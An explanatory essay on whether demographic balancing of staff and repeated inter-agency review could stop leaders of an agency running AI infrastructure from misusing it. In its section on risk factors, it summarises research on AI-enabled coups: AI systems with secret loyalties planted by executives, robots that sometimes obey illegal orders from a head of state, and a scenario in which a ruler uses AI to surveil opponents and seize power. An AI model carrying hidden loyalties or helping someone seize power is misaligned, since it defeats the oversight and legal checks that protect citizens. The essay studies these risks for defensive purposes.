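# Demographic balancing and repeated inter-agency review as limits on an agency that runs AI infrastructure

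## What danger are these two safeguards meant to meet?

Demographic balancing and repeated inter-agency review are two ways to limit what the leaders of a public agency can do with it. Demographic balancing requires an agency to draw its staff, leaders or overseers from several groups (ethnic, regional, religious or national groups, or men and women) in set or minimum shares. Repeated inter-agency review requires other public bodies to inspect the agency and report on it at fixed intervals. Armies, police forces, civil services and intelligence agencies have all worked under one or the other. The question is how far either would restrain a newer kind of agency, one that runs a country's most capable AI systems and the computing centres behind them. Neither safeguard appears to have been tested in such an agency, so most of the evidence comes from institutions that only partly resemble it.

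Suppose a government has put its largest computing centres under a single agency. The agency's head tells the operations staff to run the models over the messages, travel and bank records of opposition candidates, and to flag anything a prosecutor could use. A week later, they receive another order, to suspend the accounts of a regional government that the ruling party does not control and give security as the reason. Neither order requires soldiers, only somebody with the right credentials, and both work best if nobody able to intervene learns of them for a few months. Demographic balancing should make it harder to find staff willing to carry out such orders, and repeated inter-agency review should reduce the time the orders stay hidden.

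### Why control of AI infrastructure is power

The operating agency in this example is a public body that runs AI infrastructure and decides who may use it and for what. AI infrastructure means the computing centres, trained models and access systems that a country needs to build and run advanced AI. The access systems are the least visible part and perhaps the most important for misuse, since they hold the accounts, permissions and logs that determine who can run a model, at what scale and under which restrictions. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a paper against an arms race to build superhuman AI, uses the term more broadly to include AI laboratories and chip factories. Chip factories matter a great deal for future capacity, but managing one gives no control over what a model does today, so the narrower sense fits better here.

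Control of AI infrastructure might amount to political power partly because of its scale. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, starts from a forecast that by 2030 the largest AI company will have the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each, and busy 40% of the time, these would deliver roughly 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI software came to match human experts operation for operation, the chips could therefore run between one million and ten billion expert workers at once. Each would work 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 1,800 for an average American employee. The range spans four orders of magnitude and rests on a large assumption about AI software, but even one million expert workers would be a lot of labour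 for one office to direct.

Rulers have so far relied on people to do their work, and people sometimes refuse. Davidson and colleagues note that soldiers often decline to help with coups, and cite the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the two most senior officials of the US Justice Department resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. An office that could do the same work with AI would need fewer people to cooperate.

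Katzke and Futerman raise a similar worry, starting from international relations. People who want their country to win a race to superintelligence assume that winning would give it a decisive military advantage over other states. Katzke and Futerman point out that the company, project leader or security office in control of the system would then have the same advantage over everyone else at home, which would make a successful coup far more likely. They adopt their opponents' military premise without defending it, so their conclusion depends on it. A weaker premise is enough for the case of the spying director, who needs an advantage over an opposition party, not an army.

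Some people who build these systems share this concern. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a paper whose signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. They warn that if AI takes over AI research, a small lead could grow into a decisive advantage for one company or state and weaken institutional checks. They add that hardware limits or diminishing returns from research could slow or block this process.

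### Three risk factors

Davidson and colleagues trace the danger of an AI-enabled coup to AI that is loyal only to institutional leaders, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

AI systems can become loyal to a leader without anyone plotting it. In one invented scenario, a head of state insists that military robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers are in a hurry and train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. This kind of problem arises partly because leaders want obedient systems for ordinary reasons, and partly because nobody has a full account of what correct behaviour would be. A president has legitimate authority, and it isn't obvious what an AI system should do when the president and the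 courts disagree about what the law requires.

A secretly loyal AI system would appear to serve its institution while working for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues think an executive at a leading AI project is the person most likely to create one. Once one generation of internal systems was secretly loyal, the executive could have it build the same loyalty into the next, until compromised systems reached the government or the army. In April 2025 the group judged that researchers could train models to deceive only in basic, easily discovered ways, and that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed. They worried about a later stage, when AI does most of the development work and few humans watch it. That stage is now closer. InfoCom reports that Anthropic says its own systems completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development in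 August 2026 with only high-level supervision. This bears on the opportunity to create secret loyalties, but it isn't evidence that anyone has done so.

Exclusive access is the simplest of the three. A few executives or officials keep the best capabilities in hacking, weapons design, persuasion or political strategy for themselves, usually citing security. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a scenario very close to the case of the operating agency. A head of state cites national security to centralise all frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems) under a new government agency, and gains personal access to its AI workforce. His party wins landslides with carefully targeted messages. He uses the systems to watch the population and bring selective lawsuits against opponents, then stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. By the end he can dissolve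 the legislature without serious opposition.

Scenarios like this show that a path is coherent, but not how likely it is. All three risk factors require AI well beyond what existed when Davidson and colleagues wrote. The two kinds of loyalty also require governments or armies to have deployed AI widely. Exclusive access matters most for an operating agency because it doesn't require wide deployment and the agency's job is to decide who gets access.

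The two safeguards are also likely to help most against a leader who wants private access. As long as human staff grant the permissions and keep the logs, the leader must get past some of them, and their identity might matter. A mixed workforce would be no better than a uniform one at detecting a loyalty hidden inside a model, and only reviewers with deep technical access would have much chance of finding it. Where AI has replaced the staff altogether, demographic balancing loses most of its effect.

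### One project or several?

People disagree about whether a country should have an operating agency at all. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that AI is too dangerous to leave in the hands of oligarchs. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, looks back to the Tennessee Valley Authority, through which the United States expanded public control of hydroelectric power, and describes calls for a larger government role in managing computing capacity, electricity and data. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats such demands as a familiar reaction to every major new technology.

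Public ownership differs from centralisation, since a state could own several competing projects or license a single private one. Centralisation bears most directly on the risk of a coup, and Davidson and colleagues give several reasons why a single project might raise this risk. If one project were far ahead, no outsider would know enough to check its models for secret loyalties, and its own audits would rely on AI systems that might themselves be compromised. There would be no other project of similar ability whose systems could monitor its own. It would also face no competitive pressure to sell its best capabilities, so fewer outsiders would have them. And if the government and the army both depended on one supplier, a single hidden flaw would affect every system they used.

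There is a serious case for centralising AI development. Competing developers have a reason to hurry and neglect safety, while a single project would have no domestic rivals. It could also spend more on safety and on protecting its models from theft. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of centralised power, grants that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder to coordinate.

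Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines these benefits and finds each less certain than it looks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people across most tasks.) Regulation could reduce racing among domestic companies, and competition sometimes leads companies to scrutinise each other's systems or publish safety research. A single American project might gain a larger lead over China by pooling computing power, or it might prompt China to centralise too, erasing the gain. It would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would be a much more tempting target.

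Forethought concludes, with a great deal of uncertainty, that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power. That conclusion depends partly on how likely AI itself is to escape human control. The authors put the chance of a catastrophe from this below 10%, which is lower than many in the field estimate. A reader who thinks the chance is much higher could accept the whole argument about coups and still prefer one careful project to several hurried ones.

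Forethought also expects the difference between good and bad versions of a single project to matter more than the difference between one project and several, so it is worth asking what a good version would contain. But it warns that checks on a single project would be set by policy, which is easier to reverse than the pressure to survive against competitors. This warning applies to balancing rules and review duties, since both are policies.

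### What the safeguards consist of

A balancing rule can apply to an agency's whole staff, its key posts or the body that oversees it, and these are very different rules. In an agency of 5,000 people, split evenly between a country's two main ethnic groups, six administrators might together be able to grant unlogged access to the models. These six are the key team, the smallest set of people who could misuse the infrastructure by working together. If all six come from the director's own group, the balance among the other 4,994 does little to stop an order they never see. A rule for key posts would address this directly, but someone must first work out which posts are key, and a software update can change which ones are. A rule for the overseeing body leaves the staff as they are and is meant to prevent any single group from deciding what counts as abuse.

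The opposite of demographic balancing is stacking, in which a leader fills key posts with members of his or her own group. Counterbalancing is a separate idea, in which a government sets up separate armed forces or agencies that can resist one another, whatever the make-up of each. Public administration scholars distinguish passive representation, where members of a group are present in an agency, from active representation, where they decide differently on that group's behalf. A quota provides passive representation, but the safeguard needs something closer to active representation. It needs a rather demanding form, because an employee would have to refuse a superior's order and perhaps lose a career over it.

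Balancing the demographics of the people who run AI has a different aim from removing demographic bias from a model's output, though the two are easy to confuse. Researchers who work on bias test, for instance, whether a model rates equally qualified job applicants differently by ethnicity. A model could pass every such test and still compile a list of the director's opponents.

A reviewing agency is a separate public body that inspects the operating agency, and the review cycle is the fixed interval at which it must inspect and report. Its reviews can achieve more or less depending on whether it has the power to look, to report or to stop. The proposals of Davidson and colleagues suggest what each power would involve for AI. To look, auditors would need access to a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally to the training code and logs as well. To report, they would tell legislators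 from all the major parties what the systems can do and who is using them, and give the public a redacted version. To stop, they would need a veto over dangerous projects or deployments. An inspector who can look but not report may find the spying operation and have nobody to tell, and one who can report the operation but not stop it depends on somebody else to act.

More reviewers do not always mean more protection. If they all rely on logs that the operating agency supplies, and the director has kept the spying out of those logs, a fifth inspection will miss it just as the first four did. This is a shared blind spot, an abuse that every reviewer misses for the same reason.

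Scholars have mostly studied the two safeguards separately, balancing in work on armies, police and bureaucracies, and review in work on auditing and intelligence oversight. Davidson and colleagues want several government bodies to oversee any centralised project, but they propose no demographic rule for it. So whether either safeguard would make up for the other's weaknesses mostly has to be inferred from separate bodies of evidence.

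For balancing, that evidence has to show whether membership of a group predicts who will refuse an improper order. It may predict very little if the agency recruits people of every background for their loyalty to the director. For review, the evidence has to show whether inspectors see enough, and in time. An annual cycle is not much use against an operation that needs only the six weeks before an election. The leaders whom both safeguards restrain may also be able to repeal them, suspend them in an emergency or leave the posts vacant. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many protections on the way to seizing power. But they also suspect that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who would act only if the means were already at hand, and even a removable rule might be worth having against them.

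## Which AI bodies have such rules, and whom do they bind?

Some AI bodies already have rules about who may sit on them, but these bodies mostly give advice. The European Union and the United Nations each have a scientific panel whose members must come from many countries and include both women and men. Neither panel runs AI infrastructure or can switch any of it off. The bodies that run large public computers, or that steer government policy on the most capable models, answer to funders, auditors or a president. The conditions on these bodies concern cost, skill, location and ownership. A few partial exceptions exist, mostly in Europe's supercomputer programme.

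### The EU's scientific panel and advisory forum

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, created a scientific panel of independent experts to help the European Commission's AI Office enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. *Article 68* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission to "ensure fair gender and geographical representation" on the panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) later set the numbers.

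The panel can have up to 60 members. Each of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area (EEA), which comprises the EU member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have at least one national on the panel and no more than three. Together, their nationals must hold at least four-fifths of the seats. The Commission can depart from the national shares if a country has no qualified applicant, or if keeping to them would leave gaps in the panel's expertise. The gender rule is weaker because it requires the Commission to ensure balance only "to the extent possible". Its sole mechanism is a tie-break that favours the underrepresented sex when two candidates are equally qualified.

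The national cap makes it hard for a few countries to control the panel. A majority on a full panel is 31 people, and if all of them came from the 30 European countries, they would have to come from at least 11 of those countries. But the cap doesn't cover people from outside Europe, who can hold up to 12 seats, and the regulation sets no limit on how many of them can come from a single country. If all 12 did, nationals of eight countries could form a majority. The general duty of fair geographical representation would count against such a panel, but that duty is easier to argue away because it specifies no number.

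The panel's main power is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a model may pose a serious risk across the EU. The panel can issue an alert on its own initiative, by simple majority. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert allows the Commission to demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and request changes. The panel has no power to stop a developer itself, and it must ask the Commission to obtain any information it wants from one. A third of its members must support such a request, and the AI Office may refuse it.

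The regulation bars the experts from working for an AI developer or having a contract with one that might affect their independence, and it requires them to publish their interests. They are much less independent of the Commission, which selects them, appoints their chair and can dismiss them for breaking the rules on independence or confidentiality. The AI Office also helps to run their secretariat. This is reasonable while the panel's job is to help the Commission regulate companies, but a similar panel would be badly placed to oversee an agency that runs AI infrastructure if that agency chose the panel's members.

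The panel also probably wouldn't notice the kind of abuse that balancing and review are meant to prevent. The Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities, so the panel's remit could cover a state agency that built a model and put it on the market. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, which is one ground for an alert. But an alert on that ground would concern the model's capabilities, so it wouldn't reveal that a director was using the model to read an opposition candidate's messages.

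The Act also created an advisory forum, whose membership rules balance interests instead of demographics. Under the European Commission's *Article 67*, the forum must include industry, start-ups, smaller firms, civil society and academia, with a balance between commercial and non-commercial members. Five organisations have permanent seats, including the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity. The forum meets at least twice a year and publishes an annual report. The article has no rule on gender or geography. Announcing the appointments in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the European Commission said the selection "aims to reflect" both, a much weaker commitment than a share required by law.

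Applications for the forum closed in September 2025. Seven months later, civil society groups and researchers complained in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* that they still had no final list of members and no date for a first meeting. The Commission appointed both bodies on 1 June 2026. The delay probably did little harm to a new advisory body, but if a board that had to approve uses of AI infrastructure stayed vacant that long, the work would either stop or go unsupervised.

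### The UN panel and its cap on nationalities

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets a tighter cap for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. No more than two of the panel's 40 members can share a nationality or an affiliation, and none can be a UN employee. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general must consider geographical and gender balance when recommending members, and the General Assembly appoints them. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

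With 40 seats and at most two for each nationality, the panel must contain at least 20 nationalities, and any majority must contain at least 11. The cap also binds in practice. IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI* lists two nominees each for the United States and Germany, and one for Saint Kitts and Nevis. That distribution better suits a panel meant to prevent a few powerful countries from writing the world's account of AI than one meant to assemble the 40 people who know most about the subject. Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue but questions linger over inclusion* objects that the cap could exclude world-class experts. The resolution doesn't explain how to count somebody with two nationalities.

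The negotiators seem to have been unsure which trait mattered. A June 2025 draft limited only how many members could share a nationality (United Nations, 2025). The 17 July revision limited only how many could share an affiliation (United Nations, 2025), and the final text has both limits. Affiliation isn't a demographic trait, but it may be more useful to cap in an AI body. Two people from different continents who work for the same company could easily have more interests in common than two compatriots at rival universities.

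According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and the panel has 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions. The first co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. This balance didn't end political disagreement over the panel. The General Assembly had adopted the resolution by consensus, but it appointed the members by a vote of 117 to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States opposed giving international bodies authority over AI and, Inquirer reports, complained of "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel. A balanced membership may matter little to a government that distrusts the people who selected the members.

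The panel issues one summary report a year and can update the General Assembly up to twice a year. It has no power to inspect, and its mandate excludes military AI. Its reports draw together existing research, so a secret operation that nobody had studied wouldn't appear in them.

These panels require passive representation but rule out one kind of active representation. A Kenyan or Latvian expert may hold a seat partly because of nationality, but members serve in a personal capacity, and the EU's experts may not take instructions from anyone. The hope is that members from different places will notice different things, or be harder to pressure all at once, without acting as delegates. An operating agency would need roughly the same combination from its staff, who should refuse an improper order whichever group it would hurt. Neither panel has yet had to resist such an order, so we can't judge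 from their membership figures whether the combination works.

### Choosing people by lot

In both panels someone still picks the individuals, and a quota leaves that person free to choose for loyalty within each group.

Citizens' assemblies can avoid this problem. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot, who study a public question and make recommendations. In a stratified lottery, the organisers sort volunteers by traits such as age, sex and region, and set each category's share of seats so that the assembly roughly matches the population. They then draw names at random within each category, so they don't choose the individual members. If 51% of adults are women, an assembly of 100 would have about 51 women.

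Suppose one in ten eligible people in every group would do whatever the director wanted. A director who appointed a 40-member board under a demographic quota could fill every seat from that tenth, provided the pool was large enough. An honest lottery would put about four such people on the board on average, and the chance of it picking 21 or more, enough for a majority, would be about one in fifty billion. The benefit comes from the random selection, while the demographic categories mostly ensure that no large group is missing and perhaps help the public accept the result.

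The calculation assumes that the director can't influence the pool. Most people decline an invitation to serve, and those who accept may be unusual. Somebody also has to decide who is eligible and run the draw. A more serious problem is that ordinary citizens can't read a model's access logs without a lot of help, and the experts who help them may come from the agency itself. A lottery among qualified engineers with security clearance would avoid some of these problems, but the agency that grants the clearances would then shape the pool. For now, citizens' assemblies are another way to choose advisers, and they don't give a mixed group of people control of the infrastructure.

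### Europe's public supercomputers

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is probably Europe's closest equivalent to an operating agency. Through it, the EU, participating countries and private partners jointly fund supercomputers. Its 2021 regulation, available on EUR-Lex, provides up to €3.08 billion of EU money. Participating countries must at least match the EU's contribution, and private members must add at least €900 million.

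EuroHPC's tasks now include AI factories, which are centres built around supercomputers with specialised AI processors. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) added support for AI gigafactories in January 2026. These are facilities large enough to develop very large models and run them for many users. The Council expects the next generation of the most capable models to need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories have. The regulation also added "security-use needs" to the purposes that EuroHPC's technology should serve. Both changes bring EuroHPC closer to the kind of agency that could do harm if the wrong people controlled it.

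EuroHPC still differs from the single agency in the spying example, because it doesn't operate its supercomputers itself. It entrusts each one to a hosting entity, an organisation that represents a member state or a group of states. EuroHPC's governing board chooses the hosts. The listed criteria are technical specifications, running costs, experience, the quality of the site, the quality of service, and proof that the state will pay its share. None concerns the make-up of the staff, so a host could meet all six with administrators who all came from the same region and belonged to the same party.

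Some of EuroHPC's other rules spread control geographically. A country that already hosts a high-end or mid-range machine must wait at least five years before it can take part in a new call for another. For quantum computers the wait is two years. This is a little like demographic balancing applied to machines rather than staff. It makes it harder for one government to accumulate all the machines, although each machine may still have an entirely local staff. The result is closer to counterbalancing, since other countries would keep their own capacity if one government misused the machine on its territory. But they would have no direct way to stop the misuse.

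Participating countries also vote on EuroHPC's governing board. A Council of the European Union note on the draft amendment describes an adjustment to their voting rights for decisions on gigafactories. These votes bring several nationalities into EuroHPC's oversight, and unlike members of the UN panel, the representatives are there to represent their countries. This is the clearest exception to the pattern, since it gives a mixed group real decisions over infrastructure. However, countries get their votes as members of the venture, and the resulting mix of governments wouldn't protect an ethnic minority or an opposition party inside any one country.

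The gigafactories also have an ownership rule. The coordinator of each consortium must have its headquarters in the EU and be controlled by people or organisations established there. The Council tightened the conditions for outside participants too, to protect the EU's strategic assets and security. These rules are meant to keep foreign influence out, so they make the owners more alike. An operating agency would face the same tension, because security officials will want to narrow the set of people with access to the models, while a balancing rule is meant to widen it.

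The reviews in these provisions mainly concern money. By 31 January each year, the members other than the EU must report the value of what they contributed in the previous year, and an external auditor or a national audit authority certifies the costs. After the evaluations that the regulation requires, the Commission can reduce, suspend or end the EU's contribution, or start winding EuroHPC up. Each participating country can also veto the use of its own money for applicants on its territory. The Commission and the participating countries therefore have powers to stop something, which the scientific panels lack, but a funding cut works slowly and may not switch off a machine that is already running. An audit of contributions would show what the electricity cost, but probably not whose bank records the models had processed.

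### Agencies acting together in Washington

American arrangements involve several agencies, but this is not the same as inter-agency review. Executive Order 14409, for example, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for testing how capable AI models are at hacking (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). They consult White House officials and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials.

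Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this arrangement to create compulsory licensing, so the agencies can't block a release under it. The agencies had 30 or 60 days to set up their programmes and must maintain the testing process afterwards, but the order doesn't set a review cycle.

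The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the order in a series on AI and cybersecurity, which fits its provisions. The order directs agencies to assess companies' models and protect government networks. CISA must issue binding directives to other civilian agencies, which is a strong power over them, but the directives concern cyber defence. The order does not require anyone to check whether the NSA, or any other agency, is using a powerful model against political opponents.

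The order gives the government some of the influence over access that an operating agency would have. Officials will work with developers to choose which trusted partners receive covered models early, and CISA is to help federal agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure use them where appropriate. This has good defensive reasons, since a rural hospital can't easily find the flaws in its own software. But the order creates a channel for favoured access without requiring any outside body to inspect how officials use it. Its one provision on recruitment expands a hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists and has no demographic criterion.

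On 4 October 2026 Trump announced another cross-agency group, the Super Intelligence Force. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, Clayton will lead it. The other members include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

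The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* Counted from the announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) adds that members will examine how organisations report AI-related hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better with its existing powers. The announcement came days after AI companies agreed to voluntary safety controls and external audits, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*.

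The members do have different professional backgrounds. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* reports that Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Michael was an executive at Uber, while Clayton and Ferguson are lawyers. News accounts mention no rule about the group's demographics, and the four named members are all men. The force is to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, but consultation doesn't give them a seat or a vote.

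The force's reporting line weakens it as a safeguard more than its membership does. If a president misused AI infrastructure, the force's findings would go first to that president. Its chairman also leads the intelligence agencies, which want a larger role in evaluating advanced models, according to Outlook India, citing the *Washington Post*. This arrangement may be sensible for policy on foreign threats, but it is a poor way to find abuse by intelligence agencies or the White House. Adding a fifth or sixth department wouldn't help much, because the same president could dismiss its head. Agencies that answer to the same person can all miss the same problem, even when each has its own staff and information.

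### Where the pattern holds

| Body | Rule on who takes part | Review or reporting | Power to stop something |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | One to three nationals per EU or EEA country, with exceptions; gender balance where possible | Can send alerts to the Commission at any time | None of its own; the Commission can act on an alert |
| EU advisory forum | Balance among types of stakeholder; gender and geography only as an aim | Public report every year | None |
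| UN scientific panel | At most two members per nationality or affiliation; geographical and gender balance | Public report every year | None |
| EuroHPC | No demographic criterion listed for choosing hosts; countries wait before hosting again | Yearly reports on contributions, plus evaluations | The Commission can cut or end EU funding |
| Agencies under Executive Order 14409 | None | No fixed cycle | None over the release of models |
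| Super Intelligence Force | None announced | One report within 120 days | None announced |

In these bodies, explicit demographic rules apply to advisers, and a funder has the strongest power to stop anything. Reviews of the people who run the machines are narrower than one might expect because they concentrate on costs. In Washington, agencies mainly review AI companies or AI in general rather than one another. None of the six arrangements comes close to the mix of inspection, reporting and veto that Davidson and colleagues want for a centralised project.

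The traits that the existing rules balance would also suit a national agency poorly. Balancing nationality makes sense on an international panel, where one country might dominate. In the spying example, the director, the administrators and the opposition candidates are all citizens of the same country, so a cap on nationalities would do nothing. The relevant divisions there might be ethnic, regional, religious or partisan, none of which the EU and UN rules mention. Gender balance would transfer more easily, but it would protect against this danger only if men and women differ in their willingness to carry out an improper order.

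Recruitment would also be harder. The UN had about 65 applicants for each seat and could choose among them for expertise, region and sex at once. An agency looking for six senior administrators needs people with rare technical skills who can pass a security check and will work full time in one place. It might have only a few serious candidates for each post. If it also had to divide the posts among several groups, it could leave some empty, accept weaker candidates, or quietly reclassify posts so that the rule no longer applied. The EU allows exceptions for missing applicants or expertise even for a 60-seat advisory panel, and an agency filling operational posts would be under much more pressure to use them.

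## How could a mixed workforce stop its leaders from seizing control?

Leaving those posts unbalanced would matter only if a mixed staff responds differently from a uniform one to an improper order. The difference might be refusal, where someone whose cooperation the director needs says no or reports the order to a court, a legislator or a newspaper. It might also be active representation, in everyday decisions about which access requests to query and which odd log entries to follow up. An administrator from the region whose government the director wants to shut out may ask for a court order as a matter of routine, while a colleague from the capital accepts "security" as reason enough. That request creates a paper trail without openly defying the director.

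Refusal protects people only if the director can't easily work around it. A director who can quietly move a reluctant administrator to another post can keep replacing people until someone agrees to carry out the order. In the Saturday Night Massacre, the third official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but by then the resignations of the two officials before him had helped make the order a public scandal. A refusal that nobody outside the agency hears about may delay the director by only a few days.

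Active representation also means that a balancing rule could prevent one kind of partiality while encouraging another. An official who decides differently on a group's behalf may protect its members from abuse, or may do them favours, such as giving their party early access to a model.

### An invented key team

A made-up example shows what must be true for balancing to work through refusal. Suppose an agency's staff come equally from two groups, A and B, and the director belongs to A. The key team has eight members, and an improper order succeeds only if all eight carry it out. Each member of A complies with probability 0.95 and each member of B with probability 0.60, whatever the others do. If *a* of the team's members come from A and *b* come from B, the chance that all eight comply is 0.95ᵃ × 0.60ᵇ.

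| Key team | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|
| Eight A | 0.66 |
| Seven A, one B | 0.42 |
| Six A, two B | 0.26 |
| Four A, four B | 0.11 |
| Eight B | 0.02 |

An even mix cuts the director's chance of success from about two in three to one in nine. The first member of B lowers it the most, because each additional member cuts the remaining chance by the same proportion.

A balanced agency may still have an all-A key team. If the director can pick eight A's from the evenly split staff, the chance is 0.66 again, as if the agency had never hired anyone from B. A random draw would produce such a team only once in 256 tries, so an all-A team would suggest that somebody had arranged it or that very few B's had the right skills. The balancing rule therefore has to apply to the key team itself. The team's size also matters, and automation could reduce it below eight.

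Group membership must also predict loyalty. If members of both groups comply with probability 0.775, the average of 0.95 and 0.60, every possible team has a 0.13 chance of complying and the mix is irrelevant. That is only slightly higher than the even team's 0.11. Most of the benefit in the example therefore comes from keeping the director from choosing an unusually compliant team, and very little comes from the mixture itself.

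A director who can pick loyalists within each group can still defeat the rule. If a team had four A's and four B's who would each comply with probability 0.99, it would be perfectly balanced, but the order would succeed 92% of the time.

The example also assumes that people decide independently, which they rarely do. If all the A's on the team make the same choice, and so do all the B's, the even team makes only two independent decisions. The chance of compliance is then 0.95 × 0.60, or 0.57, compared with 0.95 for the uniform team. Balancing still helps, though much less. Real staff would probably fall between these cases, since seeing a colleague refuse or comply can encourage others to do the same.

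Staff who are more willing to refuse orders may also block lawful ones. If each member of B would refuse a lawful but unusual order one time in 20, four of them would block about 19% of such orders. At an agency that defends hospitals against cyberattacks, those refusals could do real harm.

### Do officials act for their own group?

The closest thing to a test of these assumptions is research on representative bureaucracy, the theory that a civil service should resemble the population it serves. According to the article *Representative Bureaucracy*, Kingsley applied the idea to class in the English civil service, arguing that officials had to reflect Britain's change from an aristocratic to a more middle-class society. In 1968, Mosher expected active representation from officials and thought that passive representation made government more legitimate. Both writers were concerned with whose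 interests government serves in ordinary times, a less extreme question than whether an official will defy a director.

Members of a group who work in an organisation don't always act on the group's behalf. Meier's theoretical essay proposes 15 testable hypotheses about when they do. He asks whether a group needs a critical mass, meaning enough members in the organisation before any of them will act for the group. If so, the table above would change. A lone B among seven A's might feel too exposed to object and comply with probability 0.95 like everyone else. The leaders' chance of success would then be 0.66, the same as with eight A's.

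Schools provide the most consistent evidence for active representation. Dahan and Gilad report that studies of American education have repeatedly found it, but studies of American policing conflict, and some suggest that minority officers make discrimination worse. This may be because a teacher works largely alone with a class and can quietly give a pupil more help, while a police officer works under closer command. An agency that runs AI infrastructure would have ranks, security clearances and a strong sense of mission, so the conflicting police results are probably a better guide to it than the more encouraging results from schools.

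The research is also narrower than the theory. *Trends and Gaps*, a survey of studies of representative bureaucracy, concludes that scholars have mostly studied race and gender, in a limited range of places and policy areas. It also notes a lack of work on how several identities combine in one person. Scholars have paid much less attention to region, religion and party, which might matter most in the spying example.

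Researchers have also studied whether the public responds to the mere presence of people like themselves, an effect known as symbolic representation. *Does symbolic representation matter?*, a meta-analysis of 286 effect sizes, finds a positive but weak association between an agency's demographic profile and the symbolic benefits that scholars expect from it. The association is clearer for front-line staff than for managers, and stronger in experiments than in observational studies. A key team of administrators in a computing centre works far from the front line. Balancing its demographics would therefore probably do little for public confidence, and the case for doing so has to rest on how the administrators would act.

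### Police officers in Chicago

The best evidence on what officials from different groups do comes from Chicago. Ba, Knox and colleagues (2021), in *The role of officer race and gender in police-civilian interactions in Chicago*, used records of 2.9 million shifts worked by nearly 7,000 officers between 2012 and 2015. Black officers worked on average in districts with 47% more violent crime per head. To account for this, the researchers compared officers who had the same patrol task and shift time on the same day of the week in the same month. The police department fixes each officer's rotating days off a year ahead, which largely stops officers from choosing quiet days.

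| Officers compared | Arrests per 100 shifts | Uses of force per 100 shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Black with white | 1.93 fewer (21%) | 0.10 fewer (32%) |
| Hispanic with white | 0.44 fewer (5%) | 0.04 fewer (12%) |
| Female with male | 0.61 fewer (7%) | 0.09 fewer (28%) |

Black officers also made 15.16 fewer stops per 100 shifts than white officers, a reduction of 29%. The gap was widest for Black civilians, whom they stopped 39% less often than white officers did, compared with 17% less often for white civilians. Hispanic officers were also less active than white officers, but mainly toward Black civilians, and they treated Hispanic civilians much as white officers did. Shared race or ethnicity therefore predicted milder treatment of Black civilians but not of Hispanic civilians, in the same city and under the same commanders.

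The differences were largest where officers had the most discretion. Black officers made about 27% fewer drug arrests than white officers typically do, but only about 11% fewer arrests for violent crime. This is good evidence that they made different everyday decisions, but little evidence that they would refuse orders, because nobody had ordered them to make the stops they didn't make. An administrator deciding whether to question an access request is in a similar position to an officer deciding whether to stop someone on the street, but an administrator given a direct order by the director is not.

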